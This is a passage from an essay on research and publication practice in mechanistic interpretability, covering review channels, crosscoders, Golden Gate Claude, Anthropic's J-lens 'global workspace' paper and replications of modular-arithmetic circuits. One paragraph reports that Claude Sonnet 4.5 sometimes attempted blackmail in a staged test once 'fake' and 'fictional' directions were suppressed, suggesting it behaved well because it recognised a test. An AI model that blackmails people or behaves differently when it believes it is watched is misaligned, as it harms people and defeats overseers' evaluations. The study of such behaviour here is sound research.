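Lan and colleagues similarly recommend testing on random or complete sets of data and reporting negative cases. Researchers who kept a log already have the information for most of these items, but the random sample takes much more time. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, the overall picture in a graph usually becomes clear within one or two hours, and that validation can take longer. At that pace, 20 random prompts would take 20 to 40 hours before validation, and 100 would take 100 to 200. If the method worked on a quarter of the prompts, the larger sample would narrow the interval for its success rate from 9–49% to 17–35%.

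Sampling across the activation range usually takes much less work when the claim is about what a feature represents. A researcher can divide the activations into bands, draw a few passages at random from each, and add passages that fit the proposed label but don't activate the feature. If the label fits only the top band, the researcher can report that the feature responds strongly to the concept and that its weaker activations remain unexplained.

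## Where to publish, and what review each channel gives

Where researchers publish a finding largely determines whether anyone checks it before readers see it. Mechanistic interpretability researchers mainly use five channels, and they often publish the same result in more than one.

| Channel | Speed | Checking before publication | Correction | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences and journals | Months | Reviewers whom the authors didn't choose | Slow, and many papers never change after publication | Counts most for academic careers |
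| arXiv, a public archive of papers | Days | Moderators screen submissions but don't review the results | Authors can add a new version, and the old ones stay visible | Easy to cite |
| A laboratory's own website | Whenever the laboratory is ready | Colleagues and invited readers | The laboratory can edit the page at any time | Easy to cite, and helped by the laboratory's reputation |
| The forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | Immediate | None, unless the authors ask for it | Authors can edit, and criticism appears below the post | High within the community, less outside it |
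| Chat servers such as Discord and Slack | Immediate | None | Replies come quickly but are hard to find later | Very little |

The faster channels rely on readers to find mistakes after publication, which they sometimes do well. Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at Conjecture, an AI company, posted an interim report on using sparse autoencoders to separate features. The method worked on simulated data but struggled on real models. After two readers criticised how the team had generated the data, Sharkey replied in the comments that he was now "a bit less confident in this method". Conjecture's code was proprietary, so *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the simulated part of the work and released public code.

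Comments can also report tests of older work. Lan and colleagues cite one on LessWrong in which a researcher re-examined the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference. The researcher wasn't sure how to interpret the numbers. Someone who read only the conference paper would not learn of this test. Messages on chat servers are even easier to lose, and Lan and colleagues note that scattered discussions make it harder for newcomers to learn good practice.

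Authors can easily correct a paper on arXiv, but people who cite it may miss the correction. Heap and colleagues gave their paper on random transformers a more cautious title, but an article by Lan and colleagues on keeping better track of claims still cites it under the old one.

### Distill

Distill was an online machine-learning journal that ran from 2016 to 2021 and published the first series of articles on circuits. Its editors, who included Chris Olah, wanted clear explanations and interactive diagrams to earn academic credit, as conventional papers do. About a year after the formal launch, Distill (2018) reported more than a million readers but only 12 papers. Reviewers and authors discussed each article on GitHub, where readers could follow the exchange and suggest corrections after publication.

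The editors were volunteers with other jobs, and they spent 20 to 80 hours on some articles. They admitted that some authors got slow and indecisive reviews as a result. They also worried that their high standards encouraged researchers to hold back early results.

In 2019 the journal tried reviewing a paper in public after it had appeared. Ilyas and colleagues had argued that adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a network, exploit patterns that people can't see but that help predict the right label. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) contains six invited comments and the original authors' replies. Some commenters spent weeks on experiments. Two of them began as sceptics, rebuilt one of the main experiments independently, and got the same result.

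The comments also narrowed the claim. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that ordinary patterns could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in one version of the experiment, but found no evidence of this problem in the other. The whole discussion appeared three months after the paper, which is fast for such thorough checking. But the paper was already famous, and strangers would spend weeks checking few other papers.

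In 2020, Distill began a series on circuits as another publishing experiment. It published short articles alongside critical comments, ran an open Slack channel for discussion, and told readers to treat the articles as "early stage exploratory research". Earlier contributors decided which articles to add, and an uninvolved editor settled disagreements.

In July 2021, Distill announced a pause of at least a year (Distill, 2021). The editors said they had often spent 50 or more hours on an early article, about as much work as writing a short one themselves, and several had burnt out. They blamed conflicting goals in particular, since an editor would help an author for weeks and then have to decide whether to reject the article. Some editors helped so much that authors offered them co-authorship, but a co-author can't also be an independent judge. The help also often came too late, after the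 authors had settled the article's basic design.

The editors had also stopped believing that the journal improved authors' academic credit, because open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared and conservative ones remained unimpressed by the journal. They now expected most researchers to self-publish after asking colleagues for comments. They thought this informal review was often faster and more useful than journal review, because authors have a strong reason to organise it quickly and colleagues can concentrate on helping. Journal reviewers are overworked and have little reason to hurry.

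This is plausible, but it rests on the editors' experience, not on a comparison of error rates. Informal review also works best for people with knowledgeable friends, and friends may hesitate to say that the main claim is wrong. The editors themselves listed several things that journal review can do:

- It can keep false or irreproducible results out of circulation.
- It can save readers from papers that aren't worth their time.
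- It can give junior researchers feedback that they might not get elsewhere.
- It can make rival groups respond to each other's criticism.
- It may be fairer when authors and reviewers don't know each other's names.

They doubted that journals were the best way to achieve these things and suggested focusing review on controversial and important papers. For interpretability, that would mean checking a claim that a model is safe much more carefully than a tip about training autoencoders.

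### The Transformer Circuits Thread

Olah later joined Anthropic, whose interpretability team publishes on its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Anthropic says the research there builds on the Distill series. The site lists long papers, preliminary notes and short "Circuits Updates" together, and no outside editor decides what appears.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". The team had used the same words in January 2024.

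The contents usually justify the warning. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) examines features that look alike but affect the model differently. For instance, two features both respond to "green", but only one of them changes the model's answer about the colour of grass when suppressed. The team asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out the feature that mattered in each of 10 groups of three to five features. Telling it which later features each one connects to improved its score from 0.446 to 0.355, where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. This is promising, but ten groups are too few to show how well the method works in general.

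A laboratory can also correct its own site quickly. Anthropic's January *Circuits Updates* (2024) recommended "ghost grads", a way to revive autoencoder features that never activate. In a notice above that text, the team now says its views have changed and directs readers to the March update, but this helps only people who return to the page. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), which appeared in May, still describes training with a ghost gradient loss, though the researchers may have done the training before March.

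Anthropic also publishes comments from outside researchers with some of its full papers, an idea it took from Distill. For a 2022 paper on superposition in toy models, researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced some of the main plots from an early draft without using the authors' code. Redwood found that some diagrams looked quite different if the model used another activation function. Tom McGrath at DeepMind solved one case exactly and found a solution the authors hadn't known was possible.

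Anthropic's 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders in a one-layer transformer came with a replication by Neel Nanda. The core results seemed to hold on a different model, but more than half of Nanda's features hardly ever activated, and almost all of these responded to the same direction, for reasons he couldn't work out. Readers learn more from this replication than from a typical conference review, because few reviewers rerun the experiments.

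However, Anthropic chose the commenters, mostly from researchers it had already discussed the work with. One of them, Adam Jermyn, commented in 2022 as an independent researcher and was helping to write Anthropic's Circuits Updates by January 2024. This is not improper, but it shows how hard it is to find independent judges in a small field. Distill's editors had the same problem and often had to bring in outsiders to handle conflicts of interest. Outside researchers have continued to comment on Anthropic's work, including its 2026 "workspace" paper.

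### How later papers cite preliminary notes

The lab-meeting warning does little good if other researchers drop it when they cite the work. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) is a useful test of whether they do. The October 2024 note came with a warning that it fell short of "the level of quality or rigor we hold our full papers to". A crosscoder can be a single sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, such as a language model before and after chat training. Each feature gets one direction in each model. If its direction in the original model has shrunk to zero length, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

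In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis that chat training had introduced these features. They found two ways it could be wrong. The penalty used to train the crosscoder can shrink a direction to zero even if the original model has the concept, or the original model may represent the concept with a different combination of features. In Gemma 2 2B, 3,176 features seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most failed a check for these problems. Training the crosscoder with another method, BatchTopK, largely avoided these problems.

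Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a related difficulty in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. They found that features exclusive to one model tended to activate often, respond to several unrelated things, and be hard to interpret. Their note also carries the lab-meeting warning.

Other researchers wanted to use the crosscoder as a tool. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses it to follow features through training, and introduces it with an ordinary citation as a method "designed to simultaneously identify and align features". *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, cites two Anthropic updates alongside forum posts and papers, although a reference list doesn't show how much weight the researchers gave them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) more cautiously presents the method as a first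 step "that must be followed by rigorous validation".

These papers are too few to show how often researchers drop the warning, but they suggest that researchers are more careful with a note's claims than with its methods. Borrowing a preliminary method is often harmless, because users soon find out if it doesn't work. The original crosscoder was riskier because its mistakes looked like discoveries. Minder and colleagues found similar problems in crosscoders that another group had trained independently, so reusing the method had reproduced the flaw. Authors could preserve the warning by writing "in a preliminary note" before the citation.

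### Continuous public review

At the 2026 language-processing conference ACL, Lan and colleagues proposed a public platform where researchers could post replications, negative results, unfinished experiments or a question about a single plot, and revise them at any time. They want it to supplement peer review and keep the speed of informal discussion without losing what people learn from it. Public profiles would give people credit for checking work, which currently does little for a career.

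Users would also debate guidelines there, each on its own page with evidence for and against. Lan and colleagues want the guidelines to cover only the minimum a sound experiment needs, and would drop any that prove arbitrary. They base the idea partly on MIAME, a biology standard that lists what researchers must report about gene-activity experiments so that others can interpret and repeat them.

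The most original part of the proposal would link each claim to the results and assumptions it depends on. Suppose the claim that a circuit contains no unnecessary heads depends on a particular kind of ablation. If someone later showed that this ablation was misleading, the platform would mark the claim as doubtful and alert people following it. Researchers often disagree about what a claim depends on, so they could keep separate versions of these links. AI agents would help trace long chains of links, and people would check the results.

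Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit with an imaginary study of a medical model that labels patients' descriptions as urgent or non-urgent. The study uses sensible prompts and baselines, and the auditors can reproduce its main plots, but its only measure of success is the probability of the word "urgent". A patch could raise the probabilities of both "urgent" and "non-urgent" from 0.2 to 0.4 by making other words less likely. This would count as a success, although the two answers would still be equally likely. When the auditors use the logit difference instead, they find that several components that had seemed important have little or no effect, so they reject the study's central claim.

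The platform would need many active users, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge they haven't recruited them yet. Distill's experience suggests recruiting them will be hard. At 20 hours per paper, the low end of what its editors reported, 100 papers would take 2,000 hours, roughly a year's full-time work for one person. Checking a paper should take less time than Distill's mentoring, but replicating it could take much more. Volunteers would also probably prefer famous papers, so readers might mistake a lack of criticism of other papers for approval when nobody had checked them.

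Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create "a false sense of rigor", and want reviewers to treat it as only one part of an evaluation. Requiring replication, for instance, would not have exposed the crosscoder mistake, because other researchers could train a crosscoder and find the same kind of chat-only features. Minder and colleagues found the mistake by examining how the training penalty worked and designing a new test.

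A checklist can also turn a disputed choice into a rule. In their sample steps for auditing activation patching, Lan and colleagues suggest using logit difference rather than raw probability, but the developers of distributed alignment search have warned that logit difference can exaggerate small effects. Requiring papers to report both measures would add little work and let readers see when the choice changes the result.

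## Presenting findings to the public

Most people outside the field don't read interpretability papers. They hear about findings from company posts, demonstrations or news stories, which have less room for sample sizes and failed cases. In two of the best-known examples, both from Anthropic, the company itself left out much of the detail when it addressed the public, so journalists were not solely to blame for any exaggeration.

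### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, Anthropic researchers announced that they had used a sparse autoencoder to find millions of features in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's language models. They also "clamped" some features, holding them at artificially high or low values (UCSF NeuroAI Lab, *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic*, 2024). One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and for 24 hours Anthropic let anyone talk to a version of the model with this feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, this version would recommend spending $10 on the bridge toll, and its love stories were about a car longing to cross the bridge. When Willison asked it to name a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate" (*Golden Gate Claude*, 2024).

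The demonstration was good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes, and people could test this with their own questions. Anthropic called the edit "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. This is a fair description of the edit, which targeted a single feature, but not of its effect on behaviour, since the bridge turned up in answers to unrelated questions. Anthropic also showed the public only one feature, chosen from millions, so people couldn't tell whether others would work as well.

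Five months later, Anthropic examined this in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), testing 29 features related to social bias and political views. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration increased them by only 3.9%. Strong steering also damaged the model's general knowledge, sometimes so badly that the model became unusable. However, two features, for neutrality and for multiple perspectives, reduced bias across all nine categories without much damage.

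The researchers concluded that the texts that activate a feature don't reliably predict what happens when someone turns it up, although they did for the bridge feature. In preliminary tests, ordinary prompts were about as well targeted as feature steering. Others tried to make an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, obsessed with the Eiffel Tower. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* reports that steering worked less well than directly instructing the model.

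### "MRI for AI"

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that compared the goal of interpretability to an "MRI for AI" and said he was optimistic about reaching it in 5 to 10 years. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the field's results did not support such hopes. They listed methods that had caused excitement and then disappointed, including saliency maps and the top-activating sentences for BERT's neurons. They also described how DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and how those components became less effective when the task's format changed slightly. DeepMind had just lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

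Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that a full explanation may be impossible. A large model's parameters take up terabytes, while people can only grasp an explanation about a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, the model would not need to be so large. A short explanation has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

This is a strong argument against promising complete explanations, but a weaker one against promising a scanner. Doctors can find a tumour without explaining the whole body, and a tool might detect one kind of deception without summarising the whole model. Hendrycks and Hiscott partly agree. They note that a real MRI scan shows blood flow in regions of the brain and can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron, so they think the comparison with MRI favours studying patterns across many neurons. They recommend representation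 engineering, a method of this kind that Hendrycks helped to develop, but they list only its successes. Results up to 2025 can't refute a forecast for the 2030s, but they gave the public little reason to expect it to come true.

### How the Jacobian lens works

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic made a much more ambitious claim about Claude. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they argued that language models have developed something similar to the workspace described by global workspace theory in neuroscience. The theory holds that the brain consists of many specialised systems working in parallel, and that a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a small shared workspace that all these systems can read.

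Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts with a small nudge to an activation in a middle layer. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and makes some words slightly more likely, either immediately or later in the text. A Jacobian is a table of numbers that describes the effects of all such small nudges. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

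Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final stream at the same position or a later one. Averaging removes effects specific to one text and leaves directions that generally make the model more likely to output a particular word. Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction, so the researchers can list the words whose directions are most active. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

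The J-space consists of the activations that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can produce together. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. At least one technical reader misunderstood the name and took the J-space for an ordinary subspace of the residual stream, according to a commenter in a LessWrong thread with the same title as the company's post, *A global workspace in language models*.

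### The main experiments

A word on the list might only be a by-product of the computation, so Gurnee and colleagues swapped words and checked whether the answer changed. If an activation has a coordinate of 5 along the "spider" direction and 1 along "ant", the swap makes these 1 and 5 and leaves everything else unchanged. After "spider" was swapped with "ant", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8. Over 50 two-step questions, swapping the unspoken middle step produced the answer that fitted the new step 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

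The researchers also checked whether the directions in the J-space matter more than others. They found directions for the middle steps without using the lens, then split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder while keeping the J-space part fixed, its success rate fell from 28% to 6%.

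In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers concluded that the J-space supports flexible reasoning and that practised skills can work without it. When they removed the most active J-space directions, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions.

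The weakest result came from a test of whether different kinds of question can use the same stored concept. The researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words across 16 kinds of question. The expected answer came first in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

Gurnee and colleagues list several limits. The lens can only name concepts that have a single token, and it doesn't show how concepts relate to one another. The researchers can't make sense of some of its word lists or predict which tasks will use the J-space, and they decided where the workspace ends partly after seeing the results. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

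### From the paper to the headlines

Anthropic announced the work on 6 July in *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a post for general readers. It is careful about consciousness, saying near the start that the findings don't tell us whether Claude feels anything. It also explains several differences between Claude and a brain, and admits that the lens is imperfect. It is less careful about the experiments:

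| Subject | Paper | Company post |
|---|---|---|
| Using one concept for many questions | Success in 40% of trials, or 53% at double strength | One example, France to China, in which all four answers changed |
| Removing the J-space | The researchers removed the ten most active directions at each position, although about 25 are typically active | "deleting the J-space entirely" |
| Deliberate and automatic processing | Nobody can yet predict which tasks will use the J-space | "we can make a meaningful distinction" between deliberate and automatic decisions |
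| Watching for misbehaviour | A useful addition, but not enough by itself | Optimism about catching problems that other monitoring might miss |

The France example is real, but it comes from the category in which swaps worked best. The post omits both the overall rate and the 54–70% rate for two-step questions, although the two-step result is good and would have been easy to explain.

In its video, Anthropic said, "We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us," according to Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder*. The paper supports the weaker claim that the lens sometimes finds relevant words that don't appear in the output. Axios made clear that Anthropic had not shown that Claude feels or experiences anything, but noted that the paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times.

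Other headlines were looser. Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'*, at least attributed the claim to the company. Tahir (2026), in *Anthropic study reveals the hidden 'mind' of Claude AI*, presented it as a discovery. Tom's Guide's *'We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us'* took its headline from the video and added that the AI "has created its own brain space". Much of this language resembled Anthropic's own post, which also refers to Claude's "mind" and "internal thoughts". A month later, Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, observed that both admirers and critics had often taken Anthropic to be claiming that its models are conscious. The company's denial was easy to find, but readers had to weigh it against the language of the post and the news coverage.

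### The invited commentaries

Anthropic asked outside experts to respond and published their answers with the paper as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Nanda, who leads a rival interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave the most useful response for a reader who wants to know what to believe. Nanda divided the paper into four claims and judged each separately:

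- The scientific claim is that models have a "cognitive space" in which they store intermediate results. Nanda was persuaded, though not of every detail.
- The methodological claim is that the J-lens finds this space better than the logit lens, an older method that applies the network's final step directly to a middle layer. Nanda was persuaded of this too.
- The pragmatic claim is that the J-lens is useful in practice, for example for finding out why a model misbehaved. Nanda was somewhat persuaded, and expects the lens to suggest hypotheses better than it confirms them.
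- The philosophical claim is that the space resembles a global workspace. Nanda didn't feel qualified to judge this and found it the least interesting of the four.

For the scientific claim, he also looked for other explanations. The direction for "Paris" may be roughly the sum of the directions for "France" and "capital city". Swapping France for China would then change the answer directly, even if the model never worked out the country as a separate step. Gurnee and colleagues had evidence against this, because swapping the middle step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did.

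Nanda and two junior researchers also tested the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He reports that they replicated the core claims, but the detailed results are more mixed. The experiments with several languages and with misspelt words worked. Swapping the word the model was about to report had a weak effect in the right direction. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because the researchers made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step, as the rival explanation predicts. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. The replication is decent evidence that the lens finds something real in another company's model, but it doesn't reproduce the result he had found most convincing in Claude.

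Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, were more enthusiastic than Anthropic. They called the finding a landmark in consciousness research, although they have an interest in seeing their theory succeed. Their main doubt was about "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing way information enters the human workspace. They also thought 25 active concepts was a lot compared with the three or four items people can hold in mind, and pointed out that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events.

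Some of these criticisms led to new experiments before publication, an influence reviewers rarely have on what a paper tests. When Anthropic's researchers gave the model blends of two country names, the middle layers settled sharply on one of them. The researchers also found that the active words usually formed only about six separate ideas.

Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, questioned whether the evidence about individual representations showed that Claude has a workspace. They thought the paper gave strong evidence that some representations are available for reports and reasoning, but only inconclusive signs that these form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. A workspace in the traditional sense would also have to connect specialised modules, and the paper doesn't show that Claude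 has any. The J-lens selects directions that strongly influence later output, so it may have gathered representations with little else in common. They still considered the paper the best evidence of consciousness in language models that interpretability research had produced, but remained very uncertain whether such models have experiences.

### Hoel's criticism and independent tests

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel objected to the whole approach in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He argued that the lens finds whatever the model is disposed to say, and that the researchers then treat the ability to report something as a sign of conscious access. In his view, this makes the theory of consciousness behind the paper impossible to refute, because its predictions and the evidence for them come from the same source.

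Hoel is right about the reporting experiments, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they expected some relationship by construction. But his objection doesn't explain the other results nearly as well. A direction that makes the model more likely to say "spider" doesn't have to affect how it counts legs, and the swaps failed in many trials. The method also doesn't guarantee that swapping Spanish for French will change the author but leave the continuation in Spanish. Hoel's argument is much stronger against the word "workspace" than against the claim that Claude uses unspoken intermediate steps.

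Hoel also questioned the paper's picture of three distinct blocks of layers, with the workspace in the middle. The clearest example comes from Sonnet 4.5, and Gurnee and colleagues say that the change between blocks is more gradual in some models and that showing only a sample of the layers makes it look sharper than it is. Hoel saw no sharp blocks in someone else's results from running the analysis on a range of open models, though he warned that these results were early and not an exact replication. Nanda's team found blocks in Qwen, but they were less clean, and the middle one seemed to consist of two or three overlapping bands. The three-block structure may therefore not be a general property of language models.

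Outsiders could check the method quickly because it takes little compute. Gurnee and colleagues found that averaging over 10 texts works almost as well as averaging over 1,000, and Nanda reports that a coding agent given the paper replicated the method fairly well. Within a week of the announcement, Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) applied the lens to the spider question on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. "Spiders" topped the list in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This confirms that the lens can reveal a middle step, but one example of reading doesn't test whether the model uses that step. The article also gives the 76 successes in 192 trials that Anthropic had left out of its post. *JLence* describes another reproduction, run on a laptop chip with four small Qwen and Gemma models.

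### Stating each claim separately

Nanda's approach would also work in announcements. Researchers can list their claims one by one, say how confident they are in each, and name the best alternative explanation. For the workspace paper, a reasonable list would be:

| Claim | Strongest rival explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude stores unspoken intermediate steps and uses them to reach answers | The directions for the step and the answer overlap, so the swap changes the answer directly | High for the Claude models tested, moderate for other models |
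| The J-lens finds these steps better than earlier lenses do | Its developers built the test questions, and other questions might favour another method | Fairly high |
| The J-lens helps people discover misbehaviour | They would have discovered it by reading the transcript | Low to moderate |
| The stored steps form a global workspace | The lens groups separate mechanisms together because they all affect future words | Low |

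The third claim matters most for safety, and one of Anthropic's examples shows why rival explanations need to be considered. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in a staged scenario, but it sometimes did after researchers suppressed directions such as "fake" and "fictional". Anthropic suggests that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised a test. Nanda points out that suppressing these directions also makes the model less likely to write such words, which could change what it does next, though he thinks there is probably still a real effect. It is also important to compare the tool with reading the transcript, because Karvonen and colleagues found that similar tools did not help AI agents predict the causes of a model's behaviour any better than the transcript alone did.

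Unlike a list like this, a success rate is short enough for a headline. A social media post could include the sentence "Swapping the unspoken middle step changed the answer as predicted in 54–70% of simple two-step questions." Axios quoted Anthropic's video and its post on X, so figures and caveats are most likely to reach the public if companies put them in their videos and posts. A demonstration could let visitors compare the effect of turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature with that of turning up a randomly chosen one.

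## Repeating published results

Replicating a finding can mean three different things, and a finding can pass one kind of replication and fail another.

| Kind of replication | What success shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the original code on the same data | The reported numbers really come from that code | Whether the result holds anywhere else |
| Repeating the study on new prompts, training runs or models | The result doesn't depend on one sample or one network | Whether the method makes the same mistake every time |
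| Testing the interpretation with another method | The explanation predicts things that the original method didn't measure | Whether a rival explanation predicts them too |

The best-documented disputes concern small networks that do arithmetic. Researchers can test these networks on every possible input but have still disagreed about how the networks reach their answers.

### Two algorithms for modular addition

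Modular addition works like a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Such networks "grok", meaning they first memorise the training examples and only much later start getting new ones right.

According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/113$, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. It then adds angles using school trigonometry:

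$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

A similar identity gives the sine. The network gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is the right answer. On a single circle some wrong answers score almost as well, so the network adds up the scores from five circles, each with a different frequency $w$.

The evidence was unusually complete. A sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the logits, and 433 of the 512 neurons mostly followed a formula with a single frequency. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits considerably raised the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. The results were broadly similar for other prime numbers, network depths and amounts of data, and the researchers published a notebook for rerunning the analysis.

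Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, repeated the study with a modulus of 59 and two kinds of transformer. The standard one used the algorithm described above, which they called the Clock. In the other, they fixed all the attention weights at the same value. That network also put numbers on circles but then used a different algorithm, the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm averages the positions of the two numbers, which gives a point inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and so do 0 and 4, and 7 and 9. The midpoints of all these pairs lie on the line through 2 o'clock and 8 o'clock. Every possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line on which the midpoint falls. This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 0 and 6, although the sums differ.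 The two algorithms therefore produce different scores:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left\lvert\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right\rvert \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is 0.87 for the pair 1 and 3, 0.5 for 0 and 4, and zero for 5 and 11. Several circles together can compensate for the pairs where one circle is weak. In the network with fixed attention, one circle alone gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

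When Zhong and colleagues isolated each circle in this network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula explained 75%. Someone who had tried only the Clock formula might have concluded that the network was running a slightly noisy Clock. Removing frequencies wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because both algorithms need the circles. The most useful test was whether the score for the right answer depended on the difference between the two input numbers, but nobody had a reason to check that before thinking of a second algorithm.

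The Pizza shows that the original finding depended on the architecture, but doesn't refute it, since standard transformers of about the original size still learned the Clock. As the researchers gradually strengthened attention, networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. The two algorithms together may describe only a minority of networks. A strict test for circular embeddings was met by 34% of the one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy and 6–12% of deeper ones. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for later work.

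*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) later found the same trigonometry in a very different kind of model, a diffusion-based image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures.

### Two accounts of the same network

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is roughly a set of reversible operations where doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, asked whether networks learn similar algorithms for other groups. Their main example was $S_5$, the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The network receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

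Mathematicians can represent each shuffle $a$ by a matrix $\rho(a)$, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network performs this multiplication and gives each candidate $c$ the score

$$\text{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

Here $c^{-1}$ is the shuffle that undoes $c$, and tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If $c$ is the right answer, undoing it returns every card to its place, and the sum is as large as it can be. This algorithm is called group composition via representations (GCR). The Clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

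The researchers had several kinds of evidence. Two sets of matrices accounted for 85% of the variation in the logits and almost all of the variation in the embeddings. They could extract the matrix of the combined shuffle from the neurons with a tiny error. When they removed the part of the activations that held the larger of the two matrices, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than guessing. They found the same pattern in seven groups and two architectures, with four training runs of each. The evidence was weakest for the multiplication itself, because finding its result in the activations doesn't show how the neurons produced it.

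Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the setup exactly and reached a different conclusion. They found that the input to an individual neuron from each shuffle took only a few distinct values. Each value corresponded to a coset, a set of shuffles that share a property, such as moving the first card to fifth place.

Suppose a neuron helps to check whether the first card ends up in fifth place after two shuffles. The first shuffle moves it to some place $m$, and the second moves the card in some place $n$ to fifth place, so the first card ends up there if $m = n$. Give the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron's input is the value of $n$ minus the value of $m$, which is zero exactly when the places match. Neurons in this network output zero for any negative input, so if the neuron is active, the card went elsewhere. A second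 neuron with reversed signs is active for the remaining mismatches. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of starting and final places, identify every shuffle without matrix multiplication.

Stander and colleagues tested this account by changing 128 trained networks:

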